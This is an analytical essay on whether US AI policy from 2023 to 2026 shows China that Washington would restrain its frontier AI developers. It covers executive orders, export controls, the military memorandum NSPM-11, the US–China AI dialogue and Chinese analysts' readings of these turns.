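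Officials in Beijing would also have noticed the section on the armed forces. The White House wrote that the United States "must aggressively adopt AI" in its military to keep its "global military preeminence", and recommended agreements that would give the Pentagon priority use of private computing in a national emergency. It also wanted more intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. None of this requires more powerful models than companies would build anyway, but it ties the race to war, which makes an American promise to stop harder to believe.

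### Passages aimed at China

The AI Action Plan names China less often than its reputation suggests. The introduction mentions only "our competitors", and Trump's statement on the earlier page refers to "global competitors". Rush Doshi, another of the Council's contributors, described the plan as declaring a race "with China", but he added those two words himself. The body of the plan names China in three places. It notes that China has expanded its power grid while American capacity has stagnated, asks for tests of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and devotes a section to countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Elsewhere it refers to "adversaries", "strategic rivals" and "countries of concern".

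The passages on export controls never name China either, though it is clearly their target. The White House recommended exploring location-verification features on advanced chips, monitoring more closely the countries through which smugglers might divert them, and imposing new controls on the components of chip-making machines. It also said that if allies supplied what American firms could not, Washington should use secondary tariffs and its power to control foreign products made with American technology. A week before the plan appeared, the administration had approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a powerful AI chip. Just Security found little guidance in the plan on how to weigh such sales against the aim of denying computing power to adversaries.

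Export controls hold back Chinese developers rather than American ones, but they are poor evidence that Washington would never limit itself. A cautious government might want a larger lead so that it had room to slow down when a model looked dangerous, while a government seeking dominance would want the lead for its own sake. Both would crack down on chip smuggling, and a Chinese company that couldn't buy the chips would have no way to tell which kind of government it was dealing with.

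The plan's section on international bodies is more relevant to restraint. The White House complained that many efforts in forums such as the United Nations, the OECD and the G20 had advocated "burdensome regulations", promoted vague codes of conduct that did not fit American values, or come under the influence of Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wanted American diplomats to argue instead for approaches that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

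An agreement to limit the training of frontier models would be a burdensome regulation by almost any definition, so a Chinese diplomat who hoped to negotiate one through the UN could expect American opposition. But this part of the plan is only a recommendation about diplomacy, and it may have little effect. Both Horowitz and his fellow contributor Kat Duffy noted that the administration was cutting the staff and international ties that such diplomacy requires.

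### The safety work that remained

Just Security's *The AI Action Plans*, which compares the US and Chinese plans, notes that the US plan never uses the phrase "AI safety". Similar concerns appear under other names, including "interpretability, control, and robustness" and "novel national security risks". Of the plan's 103 bullet points, 20 are in sections on interpretability, evaluation, secure design, incident response, frontier models and biosecurity.

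The AI Action Plan acknowledges that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. It proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out why a model produces the output it does), AI control and robustness against attack. The stated reason is that better understanding would let the United States use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. Patell and Guest's point about safety research applies here, since a racing government would want the same results.

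Testing similarly serves two purposes. The White House wanted the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate whether frontier models posed risks such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological or nuclear weapons. It reasoned that because America was ahead, the dangers in American models were probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". The center would test models "in partnership with" developers, who no longer had to send the government their safety test results.

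Jessica Brandt welcomed the testing but asked what would happen if a model failed. The large companies have promised in their safety frameworks to pause deployment when they lack adequate safeguards, but she noted that nobody has settled what counts as adequate or who decides. The White House settled neither question in the plan and gave no official the job of stopping a release. Without that power, the testing is a form of monitoring, much like the reports Biden had demanded.

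The White House asked for more compulsion only on biosecurity. Trump's officials kept Biden's plan to restrict where federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA, and asked for robust order screening, customer verification and enforcement mechanisms "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This would impose a real burden on American laboratories for the sake of safety. But it restricts only the purchase of DNA, so a company could meet every requirement and still train its next model as fast as it liked.

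These sections may also have been more vulnerable than they looked. Raj Korpan, writing for Brookings, argued that the administration was gutting the National Science Foundation while relying on it for work on trustworthy and interpretable AI. But Just Security argues that testing programmes could support stricter measures if serious risks appeared. An agency that can already measure how well a model designs pathogens can advise a president to act on the result. Restrictions would be easier to introduce with such testing in place than without it, even if most of the testers are there to help America win.

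### Who was meant to read it

Trump presented the plan at a summit in Washington, in what was largely a domestic political speech. He described the audience as full of "tech leaders and luminaries", according to Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025), and thanked Sacks and the hosts of the *All-In* podcast for organising the summit. He told the audience that America had started the AI race and was "going to win it". CIO Dive reported his promise to do "whatever it takes to lead the world" in AI. The subject index in the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing Executive Orders at the Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2025) includes China's president, but also coal, border security and transgender athletes.

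The next day the White House published a long list of endorsements, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025). The list includes Amazon, Meta and Anthropic, along with the National Association of Realtors, which hoped for faster housing permits, the National Mining Association, which saw a future for coal plants, and American Beverage. Just Security interprets the plan's mix of warnings about China, attacks on "woke" AI and deregulation as a way to hold together small-government technology leaders and the populist wing of Trump's movement. The order on "woke" AI is the clearest example of an appeal to that coalition. It has no passage about China, and it makes exceptions for national security systems, which a foreign rival would have most reason to care about.

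Allies were another audience, since Trump wanted them to buy American AI and copy American export controls, but the tone may have put them off. Kenton Thibaut, a China specialist, found in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans* that the White House treated partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into line. Duffy thought the plan's zero-sum framing might work at home but would be poorly received abroad.

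So the race language is more like evidence that Beijing happened to hear than a message meant for it. Deliberate deception is therefore less likely, because a government hoping to exploit China's caution would have reason to sound relaxed, and a public vow to win gives China a reason to hurry. Either the White House gave little thought to Beijing's reaction, or it assumed that China would race whatever Americans said.

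But overheard talk shows only what the speaker wanted from the people in the room. A president who privately wanted to limit the most dangerous systems, if China did the same, would still want the support of chipmakers and power companies, and might still tell them that America was going to win. He might even want Beijing to believe it, as pressure to negotiate. In the same speech, in a passage about tariffs, Trump said his administration was completing "our deal with China". A racing government is still more likely to adopt the slogan, so the slogan's likelihood ratio is below 1, but probably not far below.

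### Can a slogan tie a president's hands?

Trump gave up nothing by promising to win the race, so the promise would ordinarily count as cheap talk. But it could make a later pause politically damaging, because opponents could call the pause surrender. Fearon's account of tied hands allows for this, since it doesn't require a public commitment to be peaceful or cautious.

Officials have already used the race as an argument against stopping. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Race Isn't Real* quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning that Americans who paused for safety might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's assertion that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.) Anyone in this administration who later proposed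 a pause would have to explain why those statements no longer held, and companies could be relied on to bring them up. Joel Kaplan of Meta praised Trump's leadership on AI because it "will help us keep our foot on the gas".

This argument has some weight, but it has limits. A leader is penalized for breaking a promise only if people can see the breach, and a promise to win is vague. The White House did not define what would count as winning. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan described the objective as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware" around the world. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, so this is a race for market share, which a country could win even if it agreed not to build some especially dangerous system. Such an agreement is harder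 to reconcile with the plan's statement that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", though a president who had just signed one with Xi Jinping would presumably call it a victory.

Voters also might not punish a slowdown. Just Security cites polls in which Americans are more anxious than optimistic about AI, and Congress had rejected the moratorium on state rules despite the talk of competition. Companies with data centres to fill are the most likely to object. Their anger would matter to a president, but it is a narrower constraint than the public outrage in Fearon's model.

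Race talk may make restraint politically harder for Trump, and perhaps for a Republican heir such as Vance. But a successor from the other party could drop the language of dominance as easily as Trump dropped Biden's language of safeguards, and might be praised for doing so. Beijing can therefore learn little from it about what Washington will want in 2030.

### Leading and winning

Biden also wanted the United States to lead in AI. Sebastian Mallaby, writing with Brandt and colleagues, says Biden's policy had three objectives: to lead China in frontier models, spread AI quickly through the economy, and reduce the risks of misuse and misalignment. In his view, Trump pursued the first two at the expense of the third. A comparison of the two administrations' positions shows where their aims differ and where the difference is mostly in wording.

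| Subject | Biden | Trump in July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position at the frontier | Keep a lead over China | Have the world's most powerful systems | Mainly tone |
| Data centres | Order of January 2025 to speed building | New order with looser permitting | Emphasis |
| Chips for China | Delay Chinese frontier development | Stricter enforcement in the plan, H20 sales in practice | Mixed |
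| Open-weight models, which anyone can download | No restrictions yet, continued watch on risks | Release is up to the developer | Less caution |
| Information from developers | Compulsory reports | Testing in partnership | Aim and method |
| Standing of safety | Roughly equal to economic opportunity | Secondary | Aim |
| AI rules abroad | Promote safety principles, including with competitors | Counter Chinese influence | Aim |

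On the first three rows, a reader in Beijing had no reason to think Biden was the gentler president. Werbach writes that Biden's administration tried to delay Chinese frontier AI as much as possible, and Just Security traces its chip controls to a belief that AI might soon begin to improve itself rapidly. Officials who believe that have a strong motive to build such AI first, whatever language they use. Trump's interest in selling American technology widely could even leave Chinese companies with better chips. The National Taxpayers Union, a free-market group, considers the plan's strategy largely a departure from recent policy, but it too sees the work on frontier risks and biosecurity as recognisably bipartisan.

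The change from leading to winning is still more than a matter of style. Werbach describes Biden's race as one that a country could lead without necessarily winning, and Trump's as one that a country can and should win. The leader of an endless race has to live with whoever is in second place, and so has reason to agree on some rules with them. Xi has used similar language, urging China to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI. A race with a winner leaves the loser to wonder what happens afterwards, and the White House had promised the winner military benefits. The administration's *AI Action Plan* web page uses the milder phrase "security benefits" instead, but Chinese officials would surely read the official document too.

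The last row of the table shows the greatest difference for restraint. In Executive Order 14110, Biden committed to promoting safety principles with competitors, and in late 2024 he and Xi agreed that only humans should decide to launch nuclear weapons. The AI Action Plan does not mention that agreement, propose another, offer to discuss AI risks with China, or name conditions under which the United States would slow down if others did. Three days after its release, China published its own plan, which was devoted to global cooperation on AI.

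The omission matters because the plan has a whole pillar on diplomacy, and its biosecurity section deals with a danger that crosses borders. If an American supplier of synthetic DNA turned a customer away, that customer could try a Chinese supplier, so screening would protect Americans better if suppliers in both countries did it. The White House called international adoption of such screening "essential", and proposed to pursue it with "allies and partners".

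## Does US policy also reverse under a single president?

The Trump administration changed course on frontier models several times in 2026, once within twelve days. The changes of 2025 had followed an election that put a different party in the White House, but Trump was in office throughout 2026. Chinese officials therefore cannot assume that an American policy on frontier models will last as long as the party that made it holds the White House, or plan around the electoral calendar alone.

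### The order Trump cancelled and the order he signed

The plan for a federal review of new models followed Anthropic's announcement of an especially capable model, Claude Mythos. On 7 April, the AI company said that Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Some officials began to talk of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

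By 21 May the White House had an executive order ready and had invited company executives to watch Trump sign it, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Two days earlier, China's Foreign Ministry had confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI.

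*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by people including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had already left his post as Trump's AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted".

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), without a ceremony. Lennett found it nearly identical to the May draft, apart from one change that mattered to companies. The final order offered the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful new model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners, down from up to 90 in the draft.

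In the order, Trump gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can then give the government early access and help it choose which outside organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model next. This is meant to let defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

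Biden's reporting duty and Trump's review differ on every point that would matter to a developer, except the last:

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| What triggers it? | Mainly the amount of computation used in training | Performance on a classified test of cyber capabilities |
| Who tests the model? | The developer, which reports its results | The government, if the developer grants access |
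| What follows a bad result? | The developer reports what it did about the problem; officials gain no power to stop a release | Early access for officials and then for trusted partners, if the developer agrees; officials gain no power to stop a release |

Trump's version is weaker because companies can ignore it. But if a company takes part, officials can examine the model itself, whereas Biden's officials saw only reported results. Trump's trigger is arguably better too, since a capability test measures danger more directly than the amount of computation does. It is also much narrower, because it covers only cyberattacks, while Biden's definition of a dangerous model also included biological weapons and the evasion of human control.

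Trump ruled out using the section on frontier models to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House added on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried that officials would use such an open-ended order to gain control over developers.

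Sanders is right about the formal duties, but Thierer has a point about leverage. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2026) find no penalty for staying out, but warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. They also advise developers to allow for the 30 days in their release schedules. If companies delayed releases for that reason, it would be a form of restraint, though it would last a month at most.

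The June order reversed less than Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, suggested. He welcomed it but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". The AI Action Plan had already recommended in 2025 that the government test frontier models in partnership with developers. The June order added a classified process, put the NSA's director in charge of the threshold and set a deadline, but it did not restore the compulsory reports.

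Trump's reason for cancelling the first version may also have been mistaken. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, the China specialist Matt Sheehan (2026) notes that China has required developers to register public generative AI models and test them before release since 2023. A model must answer at least 90 percent of politically or socially sensitive test questions "correctly". Some companies waited months for approval, yet Chinese developers largely caught up with American ones over the same period, before the Americans regained some of their advantage. Sheehan thinks talent, capital and computing power matter far more than regulation. If he is right, 90 days of voluntary review was unlikely to make America lose its lead. He still expects opponents to use the same argument against any stronger rule.

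### Faster military adoption in the same week

Three days after the June order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It replaced Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, which had remained in place for more than sixteen months of Trump's second term. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

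Biden's memorandum also encouraged military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI, but a framework issued with it barred them from using AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, to suppress free speech unlawfully, or to remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework.

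NSPM-11 keeps some limits on domestic abuses. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders remain accountable for compliance. Trump added a ban on embedding ideological bias. The surveillance limit is modest because it forbids only what is already unauthorised or illegal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

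Trump left other limits for officials to rewrite. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and required it to review the directive every year after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in a client alert, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. Other officials also had 90 days to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems.

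The published memorandum has no counterpart to Biden's rule on nuclear weapons. It mentions "appropriate human oversight" only to criticize America's competitors for neglecting it. The nuclear rule may survive in the classified annex that Trump also ordered, or in other policies, but foreign governments can no longer find it in the president's main public directive on military AI. In November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, a limit that Trump had not spelled out in June.

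NSPM-11 also weakens companies as a source of restraint, because it gives developers less room to refuse military uses of their models. Trump told agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no supplier could disable an AI system the armed forces relied on, or prevent its use. He also told them to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

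The memorandum and the June order are more compatible than their tone suggests. In the memorandum, Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries and told agencies to get the best models to national security staff "without delay". In the June order, he arranged for the government to see those models early. The government can use the 30 days of early access to protect computers in places such as hospitals, and the NSA can use them to learn what a new model could do to other people's computers.

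### A model taken off the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology, on 9 June. Three days later the government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from all public users, including Americans. By 14 July, when MacCarthy and Schonander published their account, the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

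Trump had ruled out mandatory licensing only ten days before the export order. The two were legally compatible because his disclaimer covered only the voluntary framework, but a company planning a release could reasonably have missed the distinction. MacCarthy and Schonander call the episode a debacle and a setback to stable American AI governance. They report no official reason for the restriction or its partial removal.

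In June the administration, without any new law, interrupted the public release of a model that had foreign users. Stopping a company had seemed to need an act of Congress. A later president who wanted to restrain American developers might find export controls a useful, if clumsy, way to do it, at least for models with foreign users.

The controls are much weaker evidence of a wish to hold back. The government restricted foreigners and left the stronger model with approved Americans, as one would expect if it were trying to stay ahead. A cautious government might do the same to keep a dangerous tool out of reach, but Beijing would probably see another denial of American technology in either case. The strictest part was also brief, as Fable 5 was free of the controls within about a month.

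### The September dialogue

The agreement that Trump and Xi reached in May led to their governments' first discussion of AI in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the discussion on 24 September, citing China's Commerce Ministry. Xi was visiting Washington that week, and late on 25 September the White House announced a channel for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI.

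*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts, which differ in small ways. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council expected it "in November 2026". The White House also announced that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the State Council continued to call the technology AI.

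Neither government had settled much about the channel. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it was unclear what each government would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 17 November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

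Even a working channel would reveal little about restraint, because a government racing for a lead also wants to avoid a war started by someone mistaking a runaway AI agent for an attack. The dialogue could do more, depending on its agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted technical experts to compare testing methods and safeguards, and they opposed using the dialogue to negotiate reciprocal limits on AI. They were thinking partly of a May 2024 meeting in Geneva, where American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign-policy officials and the discussion turned to trade and politics.

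Their advice is sensible if the aim is to keep talks alive. But it removes the offer of American restraint in return for Chinese restraint, which would best help Beijing judge whether a US government is willing to hold back. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom they quote, wanted an agreement that included "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Trump showed no interest in one. At the time of the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

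On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported a refusal a week after the announcement. This was probably less of a reversal than the headline suggests, because Trump had agreed to exchange views and send alerts, but not to any joint limit. A Chinese negotiator would still have had trouble explaining to superiors what the dialogue was for.

### Did the November exchange happen?

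There is no clear public evidence that it did. On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* on the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). On 10 November Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, and that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

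Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent called their understanding on military AI a major achievement, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no session of the dialogue. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account recorded both leaders calling for cooperation but described no specific safety mechanism. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

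Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent saw no conflict between safety talks and competition. He argued that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

### Voluntary promises with dates attached

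At home, the administration moved toward more oversight that autumn. On 29 September, Trump and technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before those standards are set.

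Outside auditors would go further than Biden's reporting duty and would be a continuing expense, close to what Quek calls an installment cost. But the companies would pay it, and Quek's warning that a sender can stop paying applies fairly strongly to a voluntary accord. An auditor's bad report would not by itself give any official the power to delay a model.

### Visible risks or the last adviser in the room

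One explanation for the return of oversight is that the dangers became harder to ignore. Trump revoked Biden's order when the harms it anticipated were mostly hypothetical, and his officials began planning a new one after a model had found vulnerabilities in real software. The June order's scope supports this explanation, since it covers cyberattacks, the danger Mythos had demonstrated, and omits the other dangers in Biden's definition. If this explanation is right, any president, regardless of party, would have an interest in oversight once models became dangerous enough.

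A less flattering explanation is that policy depends on who last spoke to Trump. The best evidence is the cancellation in May. Mythos had been public knowledge for six weeks by then, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it had suddenly become less dangerous, but several powerful people had begun to object.

But those people got their way for only twelve days, after which Trump signed nearly the same order with a shorter review. Attributing his decisions to whoever spoke to him last could explain any outcome. That explanation would be more convincing if his decisions had followed no pattern. Instead, the administration moved from no compulsory reports to voluntary testing, then to promises of outside audits, while consistently refusing mandatory licensing at home and joint limits with China.

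The visible risks therefore explain the general direction better than lobbying does, but lobbying explains the delay in May and probably the loss of 60 days of review. Some of what looks like a lasting American interest may also be the persistence of one Treasury secretary, Bessent, who could leave. He called the bankers together in the spring, described the plan for talks with China in May, pressed for the incident channel in September and promoted the dialogue in November.

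Even a lasting US interest would not necessarily lead to restraint. After Mythos, Washington wanted to protect American banks, utilities and government networks. It could have slowed AI developers down to do this, but Trump mostly chose to give American defenders the new models first.

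## How have Chinese officials and analysts read these turns?

When China's ministries protest American AI policy, they usually object to US actions against Chinese companies. They say much less about whether the US government would ever slow down American companies. University analysts and state media discuss that question more openly, and they tend to doubt that it would.

These sources differ in authority. Spokespeople for the foreign and commerce ministries give the government's position. The newspaper *People's Daily* and the journal *Qiushi* belong to the Communist Party, so their commentaries carry some of its authority. *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid, is blunter, and the experts it quotes do not speak for the government. Academics write under their own names and may advise officials, though they too publish within limits the Party sets.

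### The 2023 order and its revocation

*Biden signs executive order on AI regulation* (Global Times, 2023), published the day after the signing, acknowledged that the order dealt with consumer protection, civil rights and innovation. But the Chinese observers it cited called the rules narrow-minded, warned that they could turn AI into a political tool in technological competition, and asked for international cooperation. One could make that complaint about almost any American policy that treats AI as a contest, whether or not it slows anyone down.

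Beijing reacted more sharply when an American order deprived China of something. In August 2023, Biden restricted American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. Within hours, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs responded in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on President Biden's Signing of Executive Order* (2023), saying that China "strongly deplores and firmly opposes" the restrictions and had protested formally to Washington. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 placed no burden on Chinese companies, so the ministry had far less reason to object to it.

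Beijing had already taken a public position on restraint when Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published earlier in October 2023, called for giving equal weight to development and *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security. It also urged all countries, "especially major powers", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. Those powers plainly included both the United States and China.

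The revocation takes up little space in later Chinese analyses. In *Behind America’s New AI Policy* (2025), Xiao Qian, vice dean of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, devotes one paragraph to Trump's January 2025 policy. She describes it as an attack on Biden-era constraints such as diversity requirements and environmental rules for data centres. She does not mention that developers no longer had to report their training runs and safety tests.

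That omission fits the order's modest effect. It is also a reason not to assume that Beijing drew a lesson about safety from the event, even though Americans discussed it largely in those terms. Eight months later, an AI governance analyst described it as ordinary deregulation.

### The Action Plan and Beijing's answer

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Li warned that a few countries and companies might keep AI to themselves, though he did not name the United States. Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) quotes an analyst who thought "two camps" were forming, with Beijing supporting a multilateral approach and Washington building a camp aimed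 at China.

Chinese officials had probably written most of their plan before they saw *Winning the Race*, though many readers took it as a reply. The plan continued a campaign that Beijing had begun with its 2023 initiative, and the Shanghai conference where Li presented it takes place every year. The timing certainly helped Li, since the American plan gave Chinese officials a contrast with their own.

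China also gave up little by drawing the contrast. A country with fewer advanced chips benefits from shared technology and from an international body in which it has a large say, so it would ask for both whether or not it was willing to limit its own models. Like an American promise of caution, Beijing's offer of cooperation is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

Xiao's article is a more direct reading of the American plan. She wrote it in September 2025 for the English-language website China-US Focus, which suggests she had foreign readers in mind. She argues that Trump, like Biden, regards AI as a key technology for national security and economic competitiveness and wants to maintain American leadership, but that his strategy is different. It relies on deregulation, faster construction of data centres, chip factories in the United States and a "try first" culture in industry.

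Xiao calls the plan's use of federal funds against strict state rules "assertive and coercive". She sees a deeper shift in it toward "permissionless innovation", the idea that companies should build without first having to satisfy regulators. She traces this shift to the "tech right", her term for conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors, several of whom had taken jobs in the administration or advised it informally. Her main example is Sacks.

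Xiao's argument implies that a president who listened to different people might regulate more but would still want America to lead. A Chinese reader who accepted this argument would have learned little about American restraint from the change of president in 2025, because neither president had offered to give up the lead.

The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump's New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025) also finds much continuity, but it treats risk mitigation as the major difference and suggests that the implications for frontier models "may be huge". Xiao's comparison would be stronger if it addressed this difference, because two governments that both want to lead may still accept different levels of risk.

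### Three steps, according to Fudan

The most detailed Chinese account of the whole sequence comes from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University in Shanghai. Six of its researchers wrote Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), which appeared in English on 24 June, less than three weeks after Trump signed NSPM-11, his memorandum on military and intelligence AI. They divide his second-term policy into three steps:

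1. Dismantling, in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order and replaced a focus on managing risk with one on growth through innovation. Project Stargate, a large private investment in data centres that he promoted, belongs to the same step.
2. Consolidation, from July to November 2025. After the AI Action Plan, Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, in which the Energy Department would combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, secure cloud systems and federal data in one research platform. The government had begun to steer resources as well as remove rules.
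3. Direct intervention, in 2026. Security agencies took a larger part in deciding how companies deploy models, which suppliers the government uses, and what limits those suppliers may impose.

The researchers conclude that the United States "is not simply shifting from deregulation to regulation". They expect light rules for industry to continue alongside strong intervention wherever the armed forces, intelligence, critical infrastructure or cyberattacks are involved. Washington wants to see new models earlier and have more say over their use without slowing developers down.

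This explains the events better than the view that Trump abolished oversight and then regretted it. It accounts for both the voluntary review of new models in the June order and the push for military adoption three days later, without assuming that anyone changed their mind. It also fits the companies' voluntary promises in September, which came after the article. It explains the order that Trump cancelled in May less well. The researchers do see Sacks's preference for speed in the shorter review period, but their history in three orderly steps makes policy look more deliberate than it probably was.

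Their main example of intervention is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to allow "any lawful use" of its models and insisted on keeping its bans on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk", but a federal court later blocked the designation. The researchers think companies have less and less room to keep such limits in national security contracts. They saw the June restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models as an escalation of the same trend.

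The government's own red lines did not reassure them. They call the mechanism in NSPM-11 "more of a policy posture than a credible political commitment", because the memorandum doesn't settle whether Congress, the courts or the executive has the authority to draw the lines. They also cite Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had commented on the AI Action Plan. He thought everything depended on implementation, and saw distrust between Congress and a White House that had behaved as if "executive power has no constraints".

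The conclusion is sound, but the first reason for it is a little strange. There is little doubt that Trump set the limits in his presidential memorandum, and he or a successor can change them. Horowitz's point supports a stronger conclusion than this one, because an administration that might ignore rules made by Congress would be hard to trust even with a statute in place.

The researchers think the memorandum's classified annex will make it hard for outsiders to judge how the United States changes its rules on autonomous weapons and human oversight. They expect other countries to watch American adoption of military AI and feel pressure to catch up.

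None of the article's 33 references is to a Chinese source. The researchers relied on White House documents, American and British newspapers, law firms and think tanks, and they took their sharpest doubt about American credibility from an American. Chinese analysts can evidently conclude from public debate in Washington that a presidential promise is weak.

### Chips as a test of sincerity

A month earlier, a paper by three research assistants at the same centre, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), called chips the most consequential and "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks on AI. It is easier to check whether Nvidia has delivered its chips than whether either side has kept a promise to act responsibly.

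By May, according to reports the researchers cite, the US Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. American rules required part of the revenue to go to the US government and the chips to pass through the United States for testing. These conditions raised Chinese fears of tampering and back doors.

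Trump blamed the lack of sales on China, which he said wanted to develop its own chips. The researchers reply that this mistakes effect for cause, since the American conditions discouraged buyers. But they also write that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers unstable. They put Chinese chips at more than 41 percent of China's market for AI accelerators in 2025. If Chinese buyers would have held back under easier conditions too, the undelivered chips are weak evidence about American sincerity.

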